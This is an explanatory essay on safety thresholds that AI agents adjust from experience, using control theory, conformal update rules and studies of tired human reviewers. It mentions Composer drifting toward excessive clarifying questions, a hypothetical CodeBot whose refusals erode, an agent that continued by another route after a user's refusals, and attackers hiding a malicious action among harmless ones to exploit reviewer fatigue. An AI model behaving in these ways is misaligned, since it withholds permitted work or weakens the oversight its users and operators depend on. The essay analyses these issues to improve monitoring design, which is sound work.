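# Stability of Safety Thresholds That AI Systems Adjust from Experience

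## Systems that set their own safety thresholds

Many AI systems have a safety threshold, a point at which the system stops acting by itself and either refuses a request or hands the decision to a person. For instance, a coding agent may run routine commands freely but ask before it deletes a database. In most systems, developers set the threshold before release and it stays fixed. An adaptive system changes its threshold during use, in response to events such as a user approving a request, a reviewer rejecting one, or an action turning out badly. An update rule, which is a formula or training procedure, turns these events into a new threshold, so developers no longer choose the threshold directly.

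Engineers in the field of adaptive control design controllers that retune themselves while they run, for machines such as aircraft whose behaviour changes in operation. By the 1980s they knew that such a controller can perform well for a long time while its internal settings drift, and then fail abruptly. A safety threshold that a system sets for itself could fail the same way, depending on where the system stores it, what feedback changes it, and how quickly.

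### An agent with a threshold of 0.5

For example, an agent might handle purchases, email and files for a small company. Before the agent acts, a scoring model gives the proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is below the threshold τ, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it escalates, which means handing the decision to a human or a stronger checker. The threshold starts at 0.5. A higher τ is more permissive because fewer actions reach it.

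The agent can err by letting a harmful action through, which counts as a miss, or by stopping harmless work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch post for a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions, warns users that the classifier may allow some risky actions and may occasionally block benign ones.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and 20 of them are harmful. These invented figures show what the choice of τ does:

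| Threshold τ | Escalations per day | Harmful actions stopped | Misses | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 18 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best row depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless escalation. The 0.5 row is best if a miss is between 7 and about 52 times as bad. The ratio may well be below that range for an agent that orders stationery and above it for one that moves money.

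Even a perfect scorer would have to escalate some actions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of all outputs is bad, and the operator tolerates only a smaller share α among those released, any method must hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. With 2% of actions harmful and a tolerance of 0.5%, the minimum is about 15 escalations a day. The agent at τ = 0.5 makes 60 because its scorer ranks actions imperfectly, and it still lets 5 harmful actions into the 940 it carries out, slightly over the tolerance.

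An operator can eliminate misses by escalating everything, but *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) says such a rule "may be safe, but it is not useful". For agents that use tools, the paper proposes first finding the thresholds that keep risk under a target, then choosing the most useful of them.

### Why let the threshold move

One reason is that scores go out of calibration, meaning that a given score stops corresponding to the same rate of harm. Suppose the vendor replaces the scoring model and the new version scores every action 0.2 lower than before. A threshold of 0.5 now does what 0.7 did before. Misses double from 5 to 10 a day while escalations fall from 60 to 20, so the people who answer the escalations notice only that they have less to do. A rule with data on the misses would lower τ to 0.3 and restore the old behaviour.

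This worry is well founded for language models. Kotte ran six open-weight models on eight datasets of structured tasks, such as extracting names or answering factual questions. The models' average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while measured error ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. Someone who set a cutoff on the first dataset would learn very little about the second. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports that frozen thresholds for language models' tool calls exceed their risk budget by more as conditions move further from those used for calibration. When the risk detector was very noisy, recalibrating online roughly halved the violations.

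The case for adaptation is much stronger for slow change than for sudden change. Kotte also tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI), an online rule that moves a threshold after each outcome so that the long-run error rate meets a target. Under gradual change over time, ACI reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4%. But when Kotte moved the threshold to a different dataset, where the model's basic error rate exceeded the target, ACI violated the target in 14 of 16 cases at every step size tried. A fixed threshold did no better. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* suggests the more cautious approach of estimating how far the traffic has shifted and recalibrating only when the shift nears the point where the frozen threshold would exceed its budget. This also makes the system much easier to test, because the threshold rarely changes.

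An accountant who pays suppliers all day and a new colleague who has never paid one probably also need different thresholds for payments. A single τ will either interrupt the accountant too often or protect the colleague too little. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a method for predicting what each person would permit. The method gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and, because one person's history is short, also uses decisions from users who have chosen similarly (collaborative filtering).

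Frequent interruptions take up users' time and can also cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who must click "approve" over and over stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives supporting figures. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, whereas the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working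 on their own projects, but these caveats don't easily explain the decline within a session.

Showing people fewer approval prompts may not make them review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action separately. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, by about 20 percentage points. Participants in that group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The two designs differed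 in several respects, so the smaller number of prompts may not be the cause.

These results matter doubly for an adaptive threshold, because the approvals of tired reviewers may also be the feedback from which it learns.

### Where the threshold sits

In the running example τ is a number that anyone can look up. Real systems often keep the equivalent somewhere less visible.

**An explicit number.** *Careful Judge* (2026) proposes a system in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and escalates the rest, with a confidence threshold that adapts as human answers arrive. The system uses each answer to improve the model immediately, but adds it to the held-out examples used to recalibrate the threshold only at the next offline checkpoint. The recalibration gives past cases different weights because selective escalation produces an unrepresentative set of human answers. This design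 and the ACI rule that Kotte tested are both research proposals. Shipped products also use explicit numbers, but the documented ones tend to stay fixed. For instance, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

**Permission rules learned from approvals.** These rules are widely used. A Claude Code user who tires of a prompt can click "don't ask again" or write a rule that allows a whole class of commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits anything. Adding a rule changes no number, but it has the same effect as a τ above 1 for the actions it covers. If the example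 agent's owner exempts a class of actions that contains 4 of the 15 harmful ones it used to stop, misses rise from 5 to 9 a day and the settings page still shows 0.5. Anthropic evidently sees the problem, because auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it is on.

A system can also generalise from approvals by itself. Yan describes Janus, a research system whose assistant turns one local decision into a broader rule. In its evaluation with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

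**A memory of past tasks.** Chatbots and agents increasingly keep notes between sessions. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort learning after release into three levels: within one conversation, through an external store that persists across conversations, and through changes to the model's parameters. They say memory features are already widely used. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the memory of Anthropic's Claude is a separate database that the model can consult much as it would an attached file. Such databases can act as safety thresholds, although nobody built them for that purpose. A note that the owner confirmed the last six supplier payments without changes may make the agent less inclined to ask about the seventh, and that shift would not appear in any setting. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that guardrails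 already weaken within long conversations, and they consider it plausible that the same happens through stored memories. Operators can at least read a memory and delete it.

**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and they contain a model's general inclination to refuse, ask or go ahead. The software company Cursor, for example, retrains the weights of its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the weights, runs evaluations to catch regressions, and releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours.

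Composer is also a real example of a threshold that moved without anyone intending it. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions whenever an edit looked risky. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues say it would have fallen precipitously without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. In the running example's terms, τ had fallen, making the system stricter, because the reward function penalised one of the two errors and barely penalised the other.

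### Frontier models and the erosion of refusals

Composer is unusual in learning from its users. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stated that the leading companies' large models learn nothing from their conversations with users, because the companies update them in separate, controlled phases and freeze the weights in between. Transformer reported the same a couple of months later. Later in 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that the labs waste their most valuable data by not feeding deployment experience back into the weights. It named one released model as a counterexample, Cursor's Tab, which predicts which edits programmers will accept and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Both Cursor models learn the same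 things for all their users. According to the essay, models that learn different things for different users had not yet appeared.

Judging by these accounts, two of the four kinds, permission rules and memories, are common in late 2026. Weights that are updated from live use exist in specialised products, and explicit numbers that adapt still appear mostly in papers.

The Oxford post does, however, describe how a threshold could drift with no attacker and no bug. Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update as people use it. CodeBot passes its safety tests and refuses to write malware. Some users object to refusals, saying for instance that they are security professionals and need the code for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Many of them are telling the truth. If the update rule rewards the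 model for satisfying users, it learns that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, and the original test results no longer describe how it behaves.

In the running example, if each objection that ends with a satisfied user raises τ by 0.0001, then 2,000 such objections raise it from 0.5 to 0.7, and misses double. Someone who checks the setting from one day to the next might see no change.

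The scenario is a thought experiment, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself thinks continual learning in frontier models is some way off. But something similar happened at Cursor, where Composer's reward favoured caution and the model grew cautious. CodeBot's reward pushes the other way, towards agreement. The direction of drift in an adaptive system can therefore often be guessed from which of the two errors its feedback penalises more. How hard the drift is to undo depends on where the threshold is stored. A developer who finds a harmful document in a memory can remove it, but no one has a reliable way to remove one learned pattern from a model's weights.

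### The vocabulary of adaptive control

Control engineers use the word "plant" for whatever they want to control. For an autopilot, the plant is the aircraft. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to move the elevator when the nose drops by a given amount. A fixed controller suits a plant that always responds the same way. Aircraft respond differently at different speeds and altitudes, so a setting that works well near the ground may be sluggish or violent higher up.

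An adaptive controller also has an identifier, which monitors the plant's commands and behaviour, estimates its current properties, and passes new settings to the controller. The difference between the predicted and observed behaviour is the error signal. The adaptation gain, η, sets how far the settings move for each unit of error. The identifier can estimate only the properties that its inputs reveal, so the theory requires those inputs to keep varying, a condition called persistent excitation.

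Control theorist Brian Anderson distinguished three time scales in his 2005 survey *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*. On the fastest, the controller and plant respond to each other while the controller's settings stay fixed. The identifier changes those settings more slowly, and the plant itself changes most slowly.

| Term | Running example |
|---|---|
| Plant | The agent's proposed actions, the model that scores them, and their consequences |
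| Controller | The rule "escalate if the score reaches τ" |
| Identifier | The update rule, which infers from outcomes where τ should be |
| Adaptation gain η | The change in τ for each unit of error, say 0.002 per miss above the daily target |
| Fast time scale | Hours to days: the agent acts or escalates, and the outcome comes back |
| Middle time scale | Weeks: τ moves noticeably |
| Slow time scale | Months: the vendor replaces the scorer, or the company's work changes |

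The analogy is slightly inexact because a textbook identifier estimates the plant first and derives the controller's settings from the estimate, while most update rules for thresholds adjust τ directly from the error. Engineers know both designs and call the second direct adaptive control.

The threshold τ needs to adapt faster than the scorer changes but slowly enough to average out daily chance, and the gain η largely determines whether it does. Suppose every miss is discovered the same day and the target is 5 misses a day. If a new scorer raises misses to 10, the error is 5, and a gain of 0.002 lowers τ by 0.01 a day. The full correction of 0.2 would take 20 days at that pace, and longer in practice because the error shrinks as τ falls. If the vendor ships a new scorer every two weeks, τ never catches up. A gain of 0.02 moves τ ten times as fast but also makes it react to chance. A daily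 count that averages 5 will often be 3 or 7, and each such day would shift τ by 0.04.

A high gain causes more trouble when feedback is delayed. If reviewers need two days to establish that an action was harmful, while τ changes every hour, the misses recorded today result from the threshold in use two days ago, and the update rule keeps correcting an error it has already corrected.

The slow time scale may not be very slow for AI systems. When Anthropic strengthened its auto mode classifier after attacks by the testing firm Apollo Research, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This improvement was made in a two-week pilot, after which a threshold calibrated on the old version would have been operating on a different plant.

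### The case for control theory in alignment

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier's complaint about much existing work is that it consists of observations about particular models, from which it is hard to generalise. Control theory offers ways to prove that a system stays stable, or to compute which states it can reach. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical circuits up to governance, and suggests which methods suit which layer. Adaptive control appears among the online methods, as a tool for monitoring a model's outputs and adjusting how people deploy it. (A separate line of research, which Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, survey, uses control theory to understand how neural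 networks work.)

Perrier's paper describes a toy model in which the weights change at each training step by a chosen amount plus random noise. A safety measure, such as a toxicity score, is a weighted sum of those weights plus more noise, and the controller tries to keep it near a target. Standard methods apply to this problem, but the toy model assumes that the weighted sum is known, and nobody can write down such a formula for a large language model. Perrier responds to the objection that formal methods are infeasible for such systems by arguing that stochastic control, which treats uncertainty explicitly, can at least estimate how much control one has.

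That reply may or may not satisfy someone who wants guarantees about billions of weights. The objection is much weaker against an explicit threshold, where only a single number adapts and the designer wrote the equation that changes it. The plant is still unknown, which here means how the scores relate to harm and how people respond when the agent asks.

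## Writing down the update rule and its error signal

When only one number adapts, the update rule fits on one line, and a designer can use it to work out where the threshold will settle. That depends mainly on the error signal, the observed quantity that the rule is meant to bring to its target. For the example agent, the two obvious candidates are the harmful actions that got through and the decisions of the people who review escalations.

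### A rule driven by misses

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, devised ACI for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. After a failure the rule makes later sets wider, and after a success slightly narrower. Applied to the agent's threshold, the rule is

τ(t+1) = τ(t) + η(α − m(t))

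Here t numbers the proposed actions, α is the target miss rate, and m(t) is 1 if action t was a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers τ by η(1 − α), and any other action raises it by ηα. If the company tolerates 5 misses per 1,000 actions, α is 0.005, and one miss cancels 199 actions without one. Over a day of 1,000 actions, τ changes by η × (5 − misses). Near τ = 0.5, raising τ by 0.1 adds about 2 misses a day, so with η = 0.002 the gap between τ and the value that gives 5 misses a day shrinks by about 4% each day and halves in 17 days.

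Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run error rate meets the target whatever the data do, and the proof takes only a few lines. Add up the changes to τ over T actions. All the intermediate values cancel (mathematicians call this telescoping), which leaves

τ(T+1) = τ(1) + η(αT − M)

where M is the total number of misses. Rearranging gives

M/T = α + (τ(1) − τ(T+1)) / (ηT)

The average miss rate can therefore exceed α only if τ has ended up lower than it began, and τ cannot fall far. Once τ is at or below 0, every score reaches it, so the agent escalates everything, misses stop, and τ can only rise. The lowest possible value is less than one step below zero, which means τ(T+1) is never under −η. Substituting that value gives the guarantee:

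M/T ≤ α + (τ(1) + η) / (ηT)

The bound is easier to interpret as a count. Multiplied by T, its last term is (τ(1) + η)/η, which is 251 for τ(1) = 0.5 and η = 0.002. However long the agent runs, it can miss at most 251 harmful actions beyond its allowance of 5 a day. Since there are only 20 harmful actions a day, the agent could miss all of them for the first 16 days without exceeding this limit. The limit permits an average of about 13 misses a day over the first month and 5.7 over the first year.

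The original theorem also limits how far the error rate can fall below the target. In Gibbs and Candès's setting, the most permissive extreme is an empty prediction set, which always fails, so the next update makes the rule less permissive. The agent has no such automatic correction, because with τ above 1 it lets every action through, but a miss occurs only when a harmful action arrives. If none arrives for a while, τ can keep rising.

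### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

The proof assumes that someone records every miss and that a threshold of zero prevents all misses. It holds for any sequence of actions, including actions that change suddenly or that an attacker chooses.

The second assumption depends on the reviewers. Suppose they catch only half of the harmful actions they see, and the company counts the rest as misses because the damage is the same. Even when the agent escalates everything, 10 harmful actions a day go ahead, 5 more than the target, so τ keeps falling by 0.01 a day indefinitely. After 100 days below zero, τ is −1. Even if the reviewers then start catching every harmful action, the agent will keep escalating everything for another 100 days.

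The guarantee also covers only an average over the whole run, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the guarantees of other conformal methods. All the misses could fall in one week or concern one employee, and a large transfer to a fraudster counts the same as a duplicate order of paper. The same inequality holds for any later period, with τ at the start of that period in place of τ(1). A period that starts with τ at 0.9 can therefore contain 451 excess misses instead of 251.

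A larger gain η tightens the bound, but a very large one makes the agent ignore the risk scores. Suppose η is 100. Each miss then lowers τ by 99.5, and each other action raises it by 0.5. The agent lets everything through until a miss occurs, escalates everything for about 150 actions, and then lets everything through again. Its average miss rate is exactly the 0.5% target, but it escalates about 750 actions a day instead of 60. A designer who checks only the long-run miss rate would not notice this.

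Gibbs and Candès discuss a milder version of this problem, in which large steps make the sets swing between too wide and too narrow. Their analysis favours a step size proportional to the square root of how far the ideal setting moves each time, which nobody knows in practice, and they settled on 0.005 because it gave fairly stable results. (Their number is a quantile level and not a risk score, so the value does not carry over directly.)

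They tested the method on daily stock volatility with a 90% target. A fixed rule sometimes strayed far from the target, for example on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI stayed within the variation expected from chance. The four stocks they present are the clearest failures of the fixed rule among the 12 they examined, although ACI did well on all 12. The test conditions were also more favourable than those an agent may face, because the true volatility was known every day. A company may discover a fraudulent payment weeks later, or never.

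### A rule driven by approvals

Reviewers' decisions arrive within seconds, so it is tempting to learn from them instead. A simple rule raises τ by ηρ when a reviewer approves an escalated action and lowers it by η(1 − ρ) when a reviewer rejects one. Actions that the agent takes without asking leave τ unchanged. If reviewers reject a share q of escalations, the expected change per escalation is

(1 − q)ηρ − qη(1 − ρ) = η(ρ − q)

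The threshold stops drifting when the recorded rejection rate q equals ρ. The update is the ACI rule with rejections in place of misses, and the same telescoping argument applies, but the rule now controls how often reviewers reject.

The rule works reasonably well when reviewers are attentive. In the running example, 8% of escalated actions are harmful at τ = 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.7, because a higher threshold sends reviewers fewer and riskier cases. If reviewers reject too many, τ falls, more harmless actions reach them, and the rejection rate comes down. The rule would also compensate for the scorer in the earlier example that started scoring every action 0.2 lower, because reviewers would start rejecting half of what they saw and τ would fall.

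Now let ρ be 0.2 and suppose that reviewers are tired and reject only half of what they should. A recorded rejection rate of 20% then requires that 40% of escalated actions deserve rejection. Interpolating between the figures for the three thresholds gives these balance points:

| | Attentive reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rejection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Escalations that deserve rejection | 20% | 40% |
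| Threshold τ | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Escalations per day | 77 | 27 |
| Misses per day | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers approve per day | 0 | 5.5 |

With tired reviewers, nearly three-quarters of the harmful actions go ahead, compared with under a quarter when reviewers are attentive. Tired reviewers approve more bad actions, and their approvals raise the threshold, so fewer bad actions reach them for review. A manager who monitors the rejection rate sees 20% in both cases, and the lower workload with tired reviewers looks like an improvement.

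More generally, if reviewers reject a share c of the actions they should reject, the rule balances when a fraction ρ/c of the escalated actions deserve rejection. When c is smaller than ρ, that fraction is above 1, so the rule cannot balance. With ρ = 0.2 and reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, for whom c was 0.136, τ would rise until the agent escalated nothing. It would then stay there, because this rule changes τ only when someone reviews an escalation.

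A designer who knows c can compensate by choosing a smaller ρ, but this works only while c stays constant. Among those testers, c fell from about 17% to 5% within a session. Holding τ at 0.5 with the fresh testers would require a ρ of about 0.04. With the same ρ and the later refusal rate, 85% of escalated actions would have to be harmful before τ stopped rising.

### What people do when they approve

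Many people approve requests with little review in their own work too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of repeated, similar requests that "after that, I stopped caring", and another described skipping review altogether when a deadline was three hours away.

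These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate their own diligence. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so approvals of such requests may be better evidence than approvals of routine ones. But people pay less attention when an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. An approval there may mean only that the action was harmless in the sandbox, and a rule that applies it to the company's live systems would learn the wrong thing.

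Rejections are ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. The interviewee may have meant to rule out the whole approach, but an update rule would record only a few rejected commands. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to decide the same way in future.

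Approval rates also depend on how a system asks. In Yan's experiment, three groups saw identical descriptions of seven overreaching actions. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these requests. People who saw only what an automatic reviewer had passed on approved 46%, and people who had first written their own rules approved 67%. For requests to read private messages, the rate was 35% among those who reviewed everything and 74% among those with rules. An approval-driven rule with ρ = 0.5 would have lowered τ in the group that reviewed everything and raised it in the group with rules, although the danger of the actions was the same.

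Part of this gap may come from selection, because participants with rules saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. But Yan's data also include a comparison within the same people. Before the task, participants had identified some of these actions as ones the assistant should never take. When 56 of those actions later came up as prompts, participants approved 24. The update rule would have to treat either the earlier statement or the later click as the person's real preference, and it is not obvious that the click should take priority.

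Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation of frequent approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newcomers. Anthropic infers that they had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of the decline in checking was therefore probably justified.

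Even so, the data don't show that approvals are a good error signal. A session on automatic approval contains no individual decisions, so a rule that counted each unprompted action as approved would raise τ fastest for people who had stopped reviewing. Interruptions may be more informative, but they mostly concern things other than safety. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% came from an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

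### The threshold changes its own feedback

So far c has depended only on the reviewers, but it may also depend on τ, because τ determines how much they have to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews. After that, reliability drops by 0.02 with each review until it reaches 0.2. Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With C = 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated.

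The same reviewer can be put into the running example, with C = 25, a fresh start each morning and harmful actions spread evenly over the day:

| Threshold τ | Escalations per day | Misses | Harmful actions that the reviewer approves | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 2 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The strictest of the three thresholds now results in the most harm. This is a serious problem for a rule that lowers τ whenever harm exceeds a target, because below about 0.5, reducing harm requires raising τ. If the company counts every harmful action carried out and aims for 5 a day, τ starts falling at 0.5, harm increases, and τ falls further.

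Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the existence of a safest middle setting follows from the assumption, as Turan says. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction agrees with the decline among Anthropic's testers. In the model, when an approval-driven rule raises τ, reviewers get fewer cases and recover, which partly corrects the drift. The lighter workload helps if the volume of work caused the fatigue, but it would not help reviewers who face a deadline or have learned over several months that the answer is nearly always yes.

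Turan's paper also offers evidence on whether reviewers' decisions have a correct answer. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less than simulated ones, but if they differ to a similar degree, τ will depend on who is on duty. An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In the simulation, when a policy escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval.

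### Agents that learn autonomy from approvals

Researchers have nonetheless built agents that earn more freedom as users approve their actions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns from each developer when to check in. A small statistical model (logistic regression) scores every proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the edit, its security sensitivity and the number of earlier approvals and denials. High-scoring actions go ahead silently, those in a middle band go ahead with a note, and the rest require approval. The agent updates the model's weights after each of the developer's decisions. For example, five approvals of edits to a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions.

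This is finer-grained than moving a single τ, because approvals for one kind of file need not loosen control over another. Hedwig also checks fixed prohibitions before it uses the learned model, and developers can inspect and revoke what it has learned. Both features limit the damage from careless approvals.

The evaluation did not test for careless approval, however. Shukla and colleagues wrote 20 decisions for an imaginary cautious developer and 20 for a permissive one, and fed each set to Hedwig three times. Hedwig then carried out two programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. It checked in 6 times for the cautious developer and 4 times for the permissive one. For the cautious developer, it caught all four operations that a language-model judge flagged as needing review, while Claude Code with written instructions caught two. These results show that the model adapts in the intended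 direction, but the evaluation did not cover months of use by a real person whose attention varies.

Hedwig infers that a developer prefers fewer check-ins if at least 90% of their recorded decisions are approvals. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, so an average user would already qualify, even if they no longer read the prompts.

Accuracy figures for learned permissions need similar care. The system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* correctly predicted 85.1% of the choices made by 205 study participants, and 94.4% of those where it was confident. Even one to four earlier queries from a user improved its accuracy considerably. But accuracy here meant agreement with people's choices, and the study found that people often granted too much or too little access, so a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes.

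### When the feedback is wrong

Tired approvals and unreported misses both corrupt the error signal. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, worked out how much this can cost an ACI rule. Let F be the number of false alarms, where the feedback records an error that did not happen, and H the number of hidden errors, where an error happened but the feedback records none. Over T steps, the gap between the actual error rate and the target is at most

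(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − H|/T + max{αH, (1 − α)F}/T

where B is the highest possible score. The first term is the start-up cost that ACI has even with perfect feedback, and it vanishes over time. The middle term grows when one kind of mistake outnumbers the other. The last covers the distance the threshold can travel when wrong feedback keeps pushing it the same way. Neither of these two terms need ever vanish.

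In the running example, suppose that only half of all misses are recorded. The rule balances at 5 recorded misses a day, which means 10 actual misses, so τ settles at 0.7. Waiting longer doesn't help, because another 5 misses go unrecorded every day.

Random mistakes can also do harm, even though they go in both directions. Suppose each action's record has a 1% chance of being wrong. About 995 of the 1,000 daily actions are not misses, so the mistakes create about 10 false alarms a day and hide a real miss only once every few weeks. Ten false alarms exceed the target of 5 even if the agent escalates everything, so τ falls without limit. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in an image-classification test, where random errors made the prediction sets needlessly large. For independent errors with probability p, their long-run bound on the gap is 2p, which at p = 1% is two percentage points,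 or four times the agent's target.

They propose two remedies, which only partly apply to an agent. One is to ignore feedback that cannot be true. If the agent has escalated everything and reviewers catch every problem they are shown, a recorded miss must be a false alarm, so the rule should raise τ anyway. This stops τ from falling endlessly and reduces the bound to p or less. It doesn't address hidden misses while τ is in its normal range.

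The other remedy is to probe, which means occasionally setting the threshold to an extreme where the right answer is known in advance and comparing that answer with the recorded one. This gives an estimate of how often the feedback is wrong, which the rule can use to correct its steps. Both extremes are safe to try with prediction sets, where a set containing every possible answer always succeeds and an empty set always fails. An agent can safely escalate every action for an hour and count the false alarms, but letting every action through for an hour would be dangerous. Doing so also would not reveal the hidden misses, because nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

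For independent errors, Wang and colleagues do all the probing at the beginning, so if reviewers get worse during the day, the estimate describes them at their best. Their method for errors that persist over a stretch of time suits fatigue better, because they probe at the start of each stretch and assume that the result holds until the next.

### Testing a signal before using it

A designer can reject many error signals with a few lines of algebra. The designer first sets the expected change in τ to zero and converts the result into harmful actions per day, as in the examples with tired reviewers and hidden misses. The designer then changes something that doesn't affect how dangerous the actions are, such as the reviewer's tiredness or the wording of the prompt, and recalculates the balance. The last check is to put τ at each extreme, where a usable signal should raise τ if the agent escalates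 everything and lower it if the agent escalates nothing.

| Error signal | What moves the balance although the actions stay the same | Agent escalates everything | Agent escalates nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, found without relying on reviewers | The share of misses that come to light | τ rises, if reviewers catch what they see | τ falls once someone finds the misses |
| Approvals and rejections | Fatigue, deadlines, the interface, who is on duty | τ rises, since few actions deserve rejection | No feedback, so τ stays where it is |
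| Interruptions by the user | Experience, the agent's speed, missing context | Few interruptions, so τ rises | τ falls, but often for reasons unrelated to harm |

Misses are the best of these error signals, as long as the company can find them. Approvals fail as a signal when the threshold is at its most permissive, which is where failure does the most harm, and the threshold at which their updates balance changes with the reviewer.

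A team that still wants to use approvals needs to measure c. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether users catch them, and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test in which the system blocks the planted action before it can take effect. It also lists supporting evidence from logs, such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings show.

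Planted cases give usable numbers fairly slowly. At two a day, the example company would need 50 days to plant 100 cases, which would measure a catch rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points. The company should also plant some cases early and some late in the working day, because an average would hide any decline during the day. If the catch rate is low or unsteady, approvals still have a more limited use. Yan suggests that a system could notice a pattern, such as repeated approvals of messages to one recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Approval clicks would then change nothing until the user made a deliberate decision about the rule.

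## Checking whether ordinary traffic can teach the threshold

An update rule with an accurate error signal can still fail to learn if the cases behind the signal are too alike. Suppose the example company employs only experienced accountants. Months of recorded misses can show which threshold suits them, but not which would suit a new colleague who has never paid a supplier. The threshold itself can also keep evidence out of the records if nobody checks the actions it lets through. A designer can look for both gaps before switching adaptation on.

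### Good performance with wrong parameters

Anderson's 2005 survey illustrates the first gap with a plant that has two unknown parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

dy/dt = −θ₁y + θ₂u

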